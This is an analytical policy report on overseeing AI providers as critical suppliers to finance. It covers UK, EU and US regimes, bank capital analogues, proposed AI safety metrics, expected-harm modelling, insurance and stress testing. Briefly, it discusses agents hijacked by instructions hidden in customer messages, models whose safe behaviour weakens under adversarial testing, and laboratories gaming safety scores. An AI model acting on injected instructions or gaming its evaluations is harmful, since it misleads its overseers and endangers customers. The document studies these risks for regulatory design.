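Britain and the European Union designate technology companies as critical to finance based on the services they supply, regardless of their debts. Designated companies must prepare for disruption but don't have to hold capital. American regulators can examine companies that do certain work for banks, and they separately designate clearing houses and payment systems that many financial firms share. These regimes are the closest working precedents for overseeing AI providers, but Britain's nine designations and the EU's first nineteen include no specialist AI provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

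### The British test

In British law, a critical third party is a supplier that the government has designated for direct oversight. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, began monitoring firms' reliance on shared suppliers in 2017, according to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024). Parliament created the regime in 2023, and the first designations took effect on July 13, 2026, nine years after the monitoring began. A regulator that took that long with AI providers would fall far behind the industry, since ChatGPT is four years old.

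Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, as amended in 2023, the Treasury may designate a supplier only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how much essential activities depend on the services, and the number and type of financial firms that use them. Unlike FSOC under the 2026 US proposal, it doesn't have to estimate how likely the supplier is to fail.

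The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) usually recommend which companies the Treasury should designate. The Treasury can also designate a company without a recommendation. The company normally has three months to respond, and the Treasury expects to decide within another three. Parliament does not debate or vote on the decision. Because the legal test is the Treasury's opinion, a company would probably find it harder to overturn a designation than MetLife did. It could still ask a court to review how the Treasury reached that opinion.

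### The nine companies

HM Treasury published the first four names in the table in July 2026, in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. It added five more on November 17, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026).

| Company | Announced | What financial firms use it for |
|---|---|---|
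| Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL | July | Cloud computing |
| Google Cloud EMEA Limited | July | Cloud computing |
| Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited | July | Cloud computing |
| Oracle Corporation UK Limited | July | Cloud computing and databases |
| BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. | November | Software for managing investments |
| Bloomberg L.P. | November | Market data and trading software |
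| Bottomline Technologies Limited | November | Payments software |
| Broadridge Financial Solutions Limited | November | Trade processing and investor communications |
| Form3 UK Limited | November | Payment processing |

The Treasury said that oversight of designated companies would apply only to specific services, such as certain technology platforms, and that it expected the number of such companies to stay small. BlackRock, for example, is the world's largest asset manager, but its comment on the designation was about Aladdin, the investment software it supplies to other institutions.

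In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, the MPs who scrutinize the Treasury's work, called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year (A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI*). The committee complained that the Treasury had made no progress on designating a major provider and had given no further information about the process (Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026)). The Treasury replied that it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions that year (Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026)).

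By early December, the Treasury had designated the largest cloud providers but had not announced that it had designated any company specifically for its AI models. The committee welcomed the July designations and said the government might need to designate particular AI firms as their use in finance grows (Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026)). The law already allows this because it covers any company whose services to financial firms meet the test.

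Regulators may already oversee some AI services, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle sell access to AI models through their clouds. The Treasury designates a whole company and tells it by letter which services are material, but the official list in the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services* gives only company names. So outsiders can't tell whether regulators oversee a bank's use of Claude through Amazon. If the bank buys Claude directly from Anthropic, the regime doesn't cover the supplier.

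### What a designated company has to do

The regulators' rules begin with six general standards, called fundamental rules. A critical third party must act with integrity, skill and prudence, manage its risks, organize its affairs responsibly and be open with regulators. More specific requirements cover governance, cyber security, system changes, its own suppliers and the orderly ending of a service.

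The company must also test regularly whether it could keep disruption to each critical service at a tolerable level in a severe but plausible scenario, and rehearse its incident response with some of its customers. It must assess its own compliance within three months of designation and every year after that. When a serious incident occurs, it must send regulators and affected customers an initial report, updates and a final report on the causes.

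These duties would probably not have prevented the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025, which happened before either regime had designated any suppliers. They would have required Amazon to test beforehand whether its critical services could withstand a severe failure, and to keep regulators informed while engineers worked on the fault.

The regulators can also order a designated company to do something or stop doing it. They could, for example, order a designated AI provider to keep an old model running for banks that had not finished testing its replacement. If an order is meant to reduce a threat to the financial system, a company that obeys it in good faith is immune from claims for damages.

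Their penalties are weaker. The law lets them criticize a company publicly, restrict its dealings with financial firms or ban those firms from using it, but the chapter on critical third parties includes no power to fine it for breaking the rules. They may impose a restriction or ban only if it won't threaten financial stability. Since the Treasury designates companies whose disruption would threaten stability, regulators could rarely ban them completely. Continental Illinois's supervisors faced a similar problem when they held back because nobody knew what forcing a change would do. The British regulators can take the milder step of banning new contracts while existing customers keep their service.

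### The EU's nineteen suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage the risks of their information technology, including technology they buy from others. Shelby (2026) points out in *The AI Resilience Gap* that this requirement covers AI systems that support a financial service.

Each financial firm must keep a register of its technology contracts. The European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets used these registers to identify the most important suppliers. In November 2025 they published a list of 19, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg, according to Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles.

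DORA's criteria include how difficult a supplier would be to replace, which the British statute doesn't mention. Firms record their own judgment of that difficulty in the register, along with some of the subcontractors behind important services. An AI regulator would need much the same information to measure customers' dependence. Britain is moving toward similar reporting. Forvis Mazars' *FCA new rules for reporting operational incidents and third parties* describes rules that will require firms to report operational incidents and their material suppliers from March 18, 2027.

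One of the three European authorities acts as lead overseer for each supplier. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes in areas such as security and subcontracting. If a supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide revenue per day for up to six months. A company with annual revenue of €36.5 billion could be fined up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million in total.

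The EU's lead overseer can fine a supplier for hiding information, but can't order it to follow a recommendation or fine it for refusing. The supplier has 60 days to accept the recommendation or explain its refusal, and the overseer can make a refusal public. As a last resort, national supervisors can require the financial firms they oversee to suspend or end their use of the service. Like a British ban, this hurts the customers it is meant to protect. British regulators can give a supplier orders, but can't fine it for ignoring them.

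A supplier's location limits how much control either regime has over it. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control EU regulators will have over American cloud providers, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. The problem would be worse for AI providers if engineers in California decided when to change or withdraw a model and regulators had designated only a European sales company. British regulators can demand information from any company in the same group, but they can give orders only to the designated one. A possible remedy is to list American companies directly, as the Treasury's November list does with BlackRock Financial Management and Bloomberg L.P.

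Some suppliers now answer to both British and EU regulators, who agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing them (the Bank of England's *UK and EU regulators sign Memorandum of Understanding to strengthen oversight* (2026)).

### Examining banks' suppliers in the United States

American regulators can oversee a bank's supplier without first designating it. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets them examine and regulate certain kinds of work that a bank outsources as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank has to notify its regulator of the arrangement within 30 days. Regulators concentrate on suppliers that serve many banks, and share their findings with those banks but not with the public.

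Regulators have used this approach with cloud computing. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon facility in Virginia that April. They could examine an AI provider in the same way if its work for a bank fell under the Act. Whether such work is covered may be disputed, because the Act lists services from the era of paper checks, such as sorting deposits and preparing statements. But the list ends with clerical, accounting, statistical "or similar functions", which could cover much of what banks use AI for.

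Since 2022, suppliers doing work covered by the Act have had to tell their bank customers as soon as possible about an incident that seriously disrupts the service for four hours or more. The ChatGPT outage of November 25, 2026 lasted 4 hours 24 minutes, long enough to count if a bank had been using ChatGPT for such work. The two outages on November 23 were too short.

The Act is less useful against an exposure shared by many kinds of financial firm, because it lets examiners check how a supplier serves banks but doesn't cover the supplier's work for insurers or investment funds. It also has no formal test for whether a supplier has become important to the whole financial system.

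Congress created such a test for financial market utilities, which transfer payments or complete trades among financial firms. Title VIII of the Dodd-Frank Act lets FSOC designate a utility if its failure or disruption could spread serious credit or cash problems among financial firms and so threaten the financial system. This power is separate from the one FSOC used on MetLife. FSOC designated eight utilities in 2012, including the Options Clearing Corporation and the operator of CHIPS, a system for large payments between banks.

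### Why a clearing house is a closer match than a bank

When one firm sells a contract to another through a clearing house, the clearing house buys it from the seller and sells it to the buyer, so neither firm has to worry about whether the other will pay. As long as both firms pay, the clearing house neither gains nor loses when the contract's price changes.

A bank's failure first hurts those it owes money, but if a clearing house's computers stopped for a day, all its members would have trouble completing trades, even those it owed nothing. Switching to a rival would be hard, because the rival might not handle the same contracts and members would need to connect their systems to it. Businesses that had built agents on a failed AI provider's models would be in a similar position.

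The rules for clearing houses are meant to keep the service running. The Federal Reserve requires the utilities it supervises to plan to resume operations within two hours of a disruption. That target is more relevant to an AI provider than a ratio of capital to assets. Title VIII also requires a utility to give regulators 60 days' notice of any change that could materially affect its risks, and the regulators can object.

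Advance notice may be the most useful of these rules to copy. An AI provider can update a model overnight, and an agent that a bank has tested for months may handle payments differently the next morning. With notice, the bank could test the new version first. Sixty days would be a long wait in an industry that releases models so often. A security fix may also be urgent, though Title VIII makes an exception for emergencies. For AI, a shorter notice period might be enough if the provider kept the old version available until the period ended.

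Unlike an AI provider, a clearing house guarantees its members' trades, so it needs collateral and other financial resources in case one of them can't pay. An AI provider loses only a customer when a bank fails. Payment systems are a better match in this respect, because some of them pass on instructions without guaranteeing payment.

Title VIII also lets the Federal Reserve lend to a designated utility in an emergency. If Congress copied this for AI providers, it would give them much of the government backstop that OpenAI said in November 2025 it did not want.

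### Failures that don't look like failures

Shelby, a researcher at Oxford, argues that rules about keeping services running are the right tool for AI but were designed for a different kind of failure. British financial firms must already set a limit on disruption to each important service, usually as a length of time. An AI model can keep answering promptly while its answers get worse, because the data it receives have changed or the provider has altered the model. That decline would not breach a limit measured in time.

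Suppose a lender decides 2,000 loan applications a day, and an update to its model raises the share of bad decisions from 3 to 5 percent. The lender would make 40 more bad decisions a day, or 3,600 over 90 days, without any downtime. A four-hour outage would delay a few hundred applications, and staff could catch up the next day.

Shelby wants firms to set limits for accuracy as well as downtime, and to decide in advance how inaccurate a model must become before they stop using it. Firms would regularly test the model's answers against cases with known answers. Shelby concedes that this is considerably harder with a model reached over the internet than with one the firm runs itself, because the customer can't see inside the model and the provider may change it without warning.

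He also proposes sorting each use of AI by its importance and by what the firm could do if the AI were unavailable. The firm might switch to another model or fall back on a simpler method such as manual work. If it can do neither, Shelby calls the dependency irreducible. One of his examples is a bank that replaces a rule-based system for monitoring payments with an AI model and then shuts down the old system. The bank may have tested the model thoroughly for accuracy and fairness, but it has nothing to use if the model fails.

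Shelby's most practical point is that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control." For example, a bank may list its call center as the substitute for a customer-service chatbot, then cut the call center's staff because the chatbot is working well.

The paper offers a method and invented examples, so it can't show how many firms have such dependencies. It also slightly overstates the mismatch, because the rules for critical third parties count serious damage to the integrity of customers' data as an incident even if the service stays up. A slow decline in a model's judgment would be harder to fit into that definition. British regulators could probably extend the definition without a new law, since the statute lets them make any rules for designated companies that they consider necessary or expedient for their objectives. The FCA has said it doesn't plan AI-specific rules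 because the technology changes too fast, so extending existing rules in this way may be the most likely route.

### Who is left out

All these regimes exist to protect finance. If a hospital and a bank use the same AI provider, the British regulators' authority covers only the service to the bank. The hospital may still benefit, because improvements made to a shared data center for banks help everyone who uses it. But if the provider had to ration capacity after a failure, its legal duties would give it a reason to reconnect the bank first.

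A wider regime would need a regulator that could judge the effects on health care, government and industry as well as finance. The British Treasury can consider whether a service is essential to the country's economy, but it must find a threat to the financial system before it designates a supplier.

Designation also doesn't relieve customers of responsibility. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) stresses that banks must still investigate their suppliers, manage the risks and plan for failures. This limits moral hazard, because a bank can't blame regulators if it picks an unreliable supplier. But a small bank has little power to make a large AI provider answer its questions. Wraight notes that 54 percent of firms in the Bank of England and FCA survey had difficulty applying their usual checks to models bought from outside.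 A single bank also can't know whether its competitors have all chosen the same backup provider.

During the consultation on the British rules, suppliers wanted to limit their costs, while financial firms wanted more information and accountability from them, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). The regulators are still working out who should pay for the oversight and how much. On November 24, 2026, they requested views on fees, with responses due by January 19, 2027, and asked for income figures from designated companies and others that expect to be designated.

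There is little evidence yet of how well the new regimes work. British oversight was less than five months old in early December 2026, and the EU's list was about a year old. No designated supplier has collapsed, so regulators don't yet know whether their powers are enough to keep a failed supplier's services running. The American law has been in force for more than sixty years, but the examiners' reports are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how many failures it has prevented.

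## What could play the part of bank capital for an AI company?

No single requirement could do everything for an AI company that capital does for a bank. A cash reserve could keep a bankrupt provider's service running while its customers switched to another. Insurance could compensate people harmed by a model, and technical safeguards that tighten as a model becomes more dangerous could prevent some of the harm. Insurance and safeguards address the danger that a solvent company's working product will do damage, which bank capital rules were not designed for.

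### How capital absorbs a loss

A bank's capital is the owners' share of its funding. The bank can lend it out like any other money, although people often describe it as money set aside. When the bank's assets lose value, the owners' share shrinks first, and the bank still owes its depositors and lenders as much as before.

Regulators set a bank's capital requirement as a share of its risk-weighted assets. Suppose a bank has $600 billion of loans, which count in full, and $400 billion of cash and government bonds, which are treated as riskless and don't count. International rules require core capital of 4.5 percent of the $600 billion, plus a general buffer of 2.5 percent, for a total of $42 billion. A G-SIB surcharge of 2.5 percent adds another $15 billion.

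| $ billion | Without the surcharge | With the surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 600 | 600 |
| Cash and government bonds | 400 | 400 |
| Deposits and other debt | 958 | 943 |
| Capital | 42 | 57 |
| Capital after a $50 billion loss on the loans | −8 | 7 |

The surcharge lets the bank absorb the loss and still cover everything it owes, though its remaining capital is far below the requirement. Without it, the bank would be insolvent and its creditors $8 billion short. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) limits dividends and bonuses at a bank that uses any of its surcharge, which gives the bank a reason to rebuild its capital.

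The surcharge makes a dangerous bank less likely to fail, but it doesn't reduce the damage if the bank does fail. If one bank's failure would do five times as much damage as another's, regulators can equalize the expected damage by making the first bank a fifth as likely to fail as the second.

Applying the capital ratio used for banks to an AI company would do little for its customers. A provider funded entirely by its shareholders would have far more capital, relative to its assets, than any bank, but it could still spend the money on chips and training, run out of cash and stop serving its customers.

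### What the surcharge has done to banks

Shareholders usually expect a higher return than lenders, so a bank that has to raise more capital may lend less. Favara, Ivanov and Rezende studied loans to American companies and found that banks with higher capital surcharges cut their lending. The companies largely made up the difference by borrowing from other banks, so the surcharge moved business away from the largest banks without much harm to borrowers.

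Banks have also lowered their scores without becoming safer. Berry, Khan and Rezende, economists at the Federal Reserve, found that the largest American banks reduce their derivatives in the last quarter of the year, which lowers their surcharges.

The United States calculates two G-SIB scores for each bank and applies whichever gives the higher surcharge. The first follows the international method. The second replaces substitutability with the bank's reliance on short-term borrowing from large investors, and uses fixed multipliers instead of shares of a world total. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the eight American G-SIBs' combined score rose 18 percent by the American method and fell 3 percent by the international one. The Federal Reserve attributes the gap mainly to the fixed multipliers, which are not adjusted for inflation or economic growth. In March 2026 it proposed dividing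 most of them by 1.2. *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) reports that by December the gap between the American and international surcharges was the widest on record, and six American banks faced a higher surcharge under the American method than under the international one.

The Financial Services Forum, the largest banks' trade group, wants a bigger cut to the surcharge than the Federal Reserve has proposed. Its paper *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* puts the average American surcharge at 2.7 percent and calls for adjusting scores for all of the economy's growth since 2012, which was 91 percent in dollar terms. On the affected parts of the score, the Federal Reserve's proposal would reduce 600 points to 500, while the trade group's would reduce them to about 314.

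The banks disagree about how to measure short-term borrowing. The Federal Reserve would count it in dollars instead of dividing it by the bank's risk-weighted assets, a change that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley support and JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America have criticized (Volkova 2026, *Clash of titans*). AI companies would probably split the same way over any formula that ranked them, each preferring the version that made it look smaller.

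American regulators are loosening bank capital rules. In November 2025 they relaxed a separate requirement that does not depend on how risky a bank's assets are. The Federal Reserve estimates that its 2026 proposals together would lower core capital requirements for the largest banks by 4.8 percent, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. On December 1, 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said she expected the rules to be final shortly but gave no date (EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*).

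### Cash, compensation and safeguards

A cash reserve is the simplest buffer to design. Harbor, the invented provider whose small model runs payment agents for thousands of businesses, has customers who would need 60 days to switch. If keeping the model running costs $3 million a day, a reserve of $180 million would cover those 60 days. The rule would have to keep the money out of reach of Harbor's other creditors and prevent Harbor from spending it on growth. A provider with the same running costs whose customers could leave in 10 days would need only a sixth as much, so this rule would also give providers a reason to make switching easy.

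The reserve wouldn't help with a faulty product. Suppose Harbor is profitable and has no debt when it releases an update that makes payment agents send money to the wrong accounts. Harbor has no lenders to protect, so a capital ratio is irrelevant. Its customers bear the losses, and Harbor records a loss only if a contract or a court makes it pay them.

Banks hold some capital against what regulators call operational risk, which includes fraud, computer failures and lawsuits. That capital is meant to keep a bank solvent after it has paid for its mistakes, but it doesn't make the bank liable for them or prevent them. For an AI company, liability rules backed by insurance could make the company liable for its mistakes, and technical safeguards could prevent them.

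### Mehta's safety buffers

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) offers the most detailed proposal for technical safeguards modeled on bank capital. Its buffers are testing, audits and restrictions instead of money. They apply at first only to models that companies use internally for research and production. Mehta starts there because companies often use their most capable models internally before they sell them, and because current law mostly applies when a product reaches the market.

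Mehta proposes the strictest rules for any laboratory designated a "Systemically Important AI Institution". A laboratory would qualify if its failure, or a security breach, could seriously affect the rest of the AI industry because of its models' capabilities, its computing power or the number of other systems built on its technology. Designation would raise the requirements on the whole company, whatever the score of any one model. The paper gives no numerical cut-off for designation.

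Three metrics determine the requirements for each model. Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a model could do if it pursued the wrong goals:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the number of computing operations used to train the model. A is its autonomy, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system seen in the industry so far. R is its reach, also from 0 to 1, relative to the most widely deployed model. Because the factors multiply, a powerful model that was sealed off would score close to zero. Mehta therefore sets a small minimum for R when a model is very capable, and regulators would recalculate the score whenever the model's reach changed.

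Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) counts the hours experts have spent red-teaming the model, or trying to make it misbehave. Each hour counts for less if the tester works for the laboratory or has limited access to the model. The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) measures, from 0 to 1, how consistently the model behaves safely when testers try to trick it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks.

### The worked example

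Mehta's appendix works through an invented Model X, which about 400 researchers at a designated laboratory use as an agent. Training it took 3 × 10^26 operations. It has many tools and can work for a long time on its own, but it is not permitted to deploy code, so its autonomy is 0.70. Its reach is 0.15, because it can write to a software pipeline that feeds the laboratory's products. Multiplying the training operations by autonomy and reach gives 3.15 × 10^25.

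The laboratory has disclosed only part of what regulators need to know, so they estimate autonomy at 0.55 to 0.85 and reach at 0.10 to 0.25. They use the top of each range, which raises the score to 6.4 × 10^25. The highest tier starts at 5 × 10^25, so Model X falls into it only because of the uncertainty. Using the top of each range gives companies a reason to disclose more.

In this example, the laboratory would gain more by showing exactly which systems the agent can affect than by fully disclosing the model's tools. Mehta blames the partial disclosure of those tools, which widens the range for autonomy, but the top autonomy figure with the central estimate for reach gives only 3.8 × 10^25, which is below the tier. The top reach figure with the central estimate for autonomy gives 5.25 × 10^25, which is enough to enter the tier.

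The table shows how 1,680 hours of testing shrink to 588.

| Testers | Hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The highest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours and a robustness score of 0.75. Model X has 588 hours and a score of 0.62, because it behaves less reliably on long tasks. It therefore loses most of its outgoing network connections, and it loses access to the software pipeline until an independent audit. The laboratory can't give it more users or tools, and independent evaluators have to test it before regulators reconsider its tier.

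Mehta stresses that all these thresholds are illustrative. The testing requirement looks too low. The laboratory is 412 weighted hours short, and its own team, credited with 0.3 weighted hours per hour worked, could make that up in about 1,370 hours, or roughly eight months' work for one person. That is very little for a laboratory that spends billions on research. Fully independent testers with full access could do it in 412 hours, so the weights favor outsiders, but a serious rule would need a much higher requirement or a separate minimum for independent testing.

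Like the simpler tests based on compute, ECAR would miss Harbor. Harbor's model took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, so even with the highest possible autonomy and reach, its score could not exceed that figure, which is about an eighth of the threshold for the top tier. Harbor might still qualify for designation because so many other systems depend on it.

### How a company could game the metrics

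A laboratory could lower its score by choosing low figures for autonomy and reach, since both are matters of judgment. Banks have lowered their risk-weighted assets in a similar way, by making favorable assumptions in their own risk models. Regulators responded by setting a floor for a bank's own figure at 72.5 percent of what a standard method gives. If the standard method gives $600 billion and the bank's model gives $400 billion, the bank has to use $435 billion.

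Mehta proposes standard tables that would lead any trained evaluator to the same figures. Companies would publish their own score beside the standard one so that outsiders could see the difference. Auditors could check the inputs and penalize serious misreporting. A company couldn't lower its requirements by skipping tests, because too few hours of testing would bring separate restrictions. To stop companies from adding hours of easy tests, regulators would discount tests that repeat what others have already tried.

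Laboratories could also game the rules by timing a model's development around them. If a laboratory expects a strict rule to apply once its model reaches a certain capability, it may rush to get there first or hide its progress. Mehta proposes tightening requirements gradually, based on recent trends, and letting regulators act at once if a test finds a dangerous ability. The requirements would rise for all designated laboratories when capabilities were advancing quickly and fall when progress slowed. Bank regulators have a similar tool, a capital buffer they can raise during credit booms. The AI version would use weeks or months of data because waiting for years of data would be too slow.

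These replies deal better with false reporting than with real changes that don't reduce the danger. A laboratory that learned to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing would cut its ECAR by nine-tenths. Mehta calls C "effective" training compute but doesn't explain how to adjust it for better methods. Autonomy and reach are also measured relative to the industry's most extreme system. If a rival released an agent twice as autonomous as the current most autonomous one, Model X's autonomy would fall from 0.70 to 0.35 and its overall score would halve, although Model X hadn't changed.

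Mehta concedes that "AI capital" is harder to verify than financial capital because no accounting rule makes the figures add up. He also raises the objection that tiers and ratios might give false assurance by looking more rigorous than they are. He therefore proposes trying the metrics in a voluntary pilot first and treating them as measurements that could be wrong.

### From expected loss to expected harm

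Two Federal Reserve economists have a more basic objection to measuring AI safety with one ratio. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, give their own views and not the Federal Reserve's, and they call the paper preliminary. They begin with the formula banks use for credit losses:

expected loss = PD × LGD × EAD

PD is the probability that a borrower defaults, LGD (loss given default) is the share of the amount owed that the bank then loses, and EAD (exposure at default) is the amount owed. If a $10 million loan has a 2 percent chance of default and the bank would lose 40 percent of it in a default, the expected loss is $80,000. The bank covers that average loss through the interest it charges and holds capital for losses far above the average.

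Nagaraj and Lee's version for an AI agent has the same shape:

expected harm ≈ PHA × SGH × BR

PHA is the probability of a harmful action, SGH is the severity of the harm after any recovery, and BR is the blast radius, meaning how many accounts, records or systems the action can reach. To find PHA, they start with h, the chance that any single step is harmful. If an agent takes T steps before a person reviews its work, and h is the same at each step, the chance that every step is harmless is (1 − h)^T. The chance of at least one harmful step is therefore

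PHA = 1 − (1 − h)^T

They use an h of 0.004 in normal conditions and 0.18 when someone is attacking the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a customer's message.

| Steps before review | Normal conditions | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 4.7% | 90.8% |
| 24 | 9.2% | 99.1% |
| 100 | 33.0% | Almost 100% |

A risk that looks negligible at each step becomes serious when nobody checks the agent for a long time. Under Nagaraj and Lee's formula, doubling the number of steps almost doubles the risk, as the rows for 12 and 24 steps show, although they write that it more than doubles.

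An attack also worsens the other two factors. In their simulation, the recoverable share of the harm falls from 85 to 25 percent, and the blast radius grows by a factor of 2.5. Suppose a harmful action costs $500 for each account it reaches and normally reaches 1,000 accounts. With 12 steps before review, the expected harm is about $3,500 in normal conditions and $851,000 under attack, roughly 240 times as much. Because the factors get worse together, estimating each one separately and multiplying the averages understated the average loss in the simulation by more than half.

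### Three reasons why there is no AI capital

A bank's losses are all measured in money, so it can hold a single sum of capital against the total. But an AI agent might leak customers' data, lose money and break a law in the same session. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible way to convert these harms into a single number, and that a formula that does so hides a value judgment.

Their second reason is that safeguards aren't interchangeable. A dollar of capital can cover a loss on a mortgage or on a corporate loan, but a company can't use spare human reviewers to reverse a payment. Each additional unit of the same safeguard also helps less. In the simulation, the first unit of human review reduced a measure of severe losses by about $4,056, and the last by $589.

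The last reason is that some harm can't be undone. A bank can cover a loss later, but nobody can take back stolen data once it has spread. Nagaraj and Lee argue that only prevention works against this kind of harm, for example never giving the agent permission to make an irrevocable payment.

They turn this last point into a test. If a catastrophe costs at least $50,000 and happens in 0.59 percent of sessions, it accounts for 59 percent of the worst 1 percent of sessions, and the average loss in that worst 1 percent must be at least about $29,700. A company that limits that average to $2,500 cannot meet its limit through any amount of detection or recovery.

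The proof assumes that human review can't stop the irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee admit that if review can stop it, prevention becomes partly replaceable. In their simulation, the average loss in the worst sessions is about $148,000, so reviewers would have to stop more than 98 percent of catastrophic actions to bring it under $2,500. That would be very hard for a person checking an agent's work but not impossible, especially if the system holds every large payment until someone approves it.

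All the numbers are illustrative, chosen to show how the model behaves. The paper calls estimating real ones the central unsolved problem. Past incidents are a poor guide to h because attackers change their methods. The model also assumes that a single common factor, such as an attack, drives the worst outcomes.

### A risk that more users don't dilute

Nagaraj and Lee also prove that adding users can't reduce the risk per user from a fault in a model they all share, which agrees with the earlier arithmetic on correlated errors. If a shared fault has a 0.5 percent chance of occurring and would cost each user $100,000, it adds $500 to each user's average loss but $50,000 to their average loss in the worst 1 percent of cases, whether the model has a thousand users or a million.

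In their simulation, one agent needs a buffer equivalent to $2,245 to cover its recoverable losses in all but the worst 1 percent of cases. The buffer needed per agent falls to $153 when there are 256 independent agents, but only to $782 when all 256 run on the same model.

Spreading agents across models from different providers helps, but it would not remove all common risk. If agents rely more on one another's output in a crisis, they start to make the same mistakes, even when they all run on different models.

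### Does the argument rule out reserves and insurance?

Nagaraj and Lee make a strong case against a single safety ratio, which would let a company make up for a missing control over payments by adding reviewers. Mehta's proposal partly avoids this problem because it keeps three separate metrics and responds with specific restrictions. ECAR itself is more vulnerable to the objection because it reduces a model's potential for damage to one number.

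The argument doesn't apply to a cash reserve for keeping a service running. Such a reserve pays for electricity, rent and wages, which all have prices, and it isn't meant to undo harm. The hard part is estimating how long customers need to switch providers.

Compulsory insurance is harder to rule out. Courts already put a price on injuries and lost privacy when they award damages, and a law could set those prices openly. The same insurance fund can pay for a leaked record or a lost payment, even if one safeguard can't substitute for another. Insurance can also repay some losses from irreversible actions. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's main examples, an irrevocable transfer of about $80,000, the customer can't get the money back from the recipient, but an insurer can reimburse the customer. Money is a poor substitute for a life, so insurance would have to supplement prevention.

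Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance could also reduce harm. A company with $20 billion of assets that could cause $100 billion of damage has little financial reason to worry about the last $80 billion, because it couldn't pay it. An insurer that would have to pay has a reason to inspect the company, charge more for risky behavior or refuse cover until the company fixes a problem. But insurance also creates moral hazard, and Trout argues that the net effect depends on whether the insurer's pressure outweighs it.

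Trout doubts that the market will produce this kind of insurance on its own. He would require cover only for catastrophic harm, from a specialized insurer, ideally one that a few major AI developers own together. He would not let a developer rely on an insurer it owns alone, because the risk would stay inside the company. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the idea, though he notes that the company did not fund the research.

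Businesses that share a model can all suffer losses at once, which is a bigger obstacle to insurance than the three reasons why AI has no capital. Suppose 2,000 businesses use a model, and each has a 0.5 percent chance a year of a $20 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about ten claims in a typical year, totaling $200 million, which premiums of $100,000 per business would cover. If all the losses come from one shared fault, the average annual cost is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $40 billion when the fault occurs. An insurer owned by a handful of developers would have little other business to spread that loss across.

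*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that private insurers could, with strain, cover catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions of dollars. It considers larger ones, such as a collapse of critical infrastructure, almost impossible to insure privately, and says insurers have trouble pricing or controlling criminal misuse. A law could therefore require developers to carry as much insurance as the market can bear, but it would also have to make them liable, because liability insurance pays only what the insured company legally owes. Beyond that limit, victims would go without compensation unless the government paid, and if developers expected it to pay, they would have less reason to prevent the largest disasters.

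## Can AI providers be stress tested as banks are?

Regulators could stress test AI providers, but they shouldn't copy the yearly American test of bank capital, which measures whether a bank could absorb its losses in a recession. An AI provider's customers need to know how quickly it could restore a failed service or withdraw a faulty model, and whether they could move elsewhere in the meantime. Central banks already run cyber exercises that test banks in similar ways.

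### How a bank stress test works

The Federal Reserve tests banks against a hypothetical recession. In its 2026 scenario, unemployment rises to 10 percent, house prices fall by about 30 percent and commercial property prices fall by 39 percent, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). The Federal Reserve then uses its own models to estimate what each of 32 large banks would lose on loans and trading, and what it would earn, during the recession.

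The table follows an invented bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets.

| Step | $ billion | Share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| Capital before the recession | 60 | 12% |
| Income before losses | +20 | +4% |
| Losses on loans and trading | −40 | −8% |
| Capital left | 40 | 8% |

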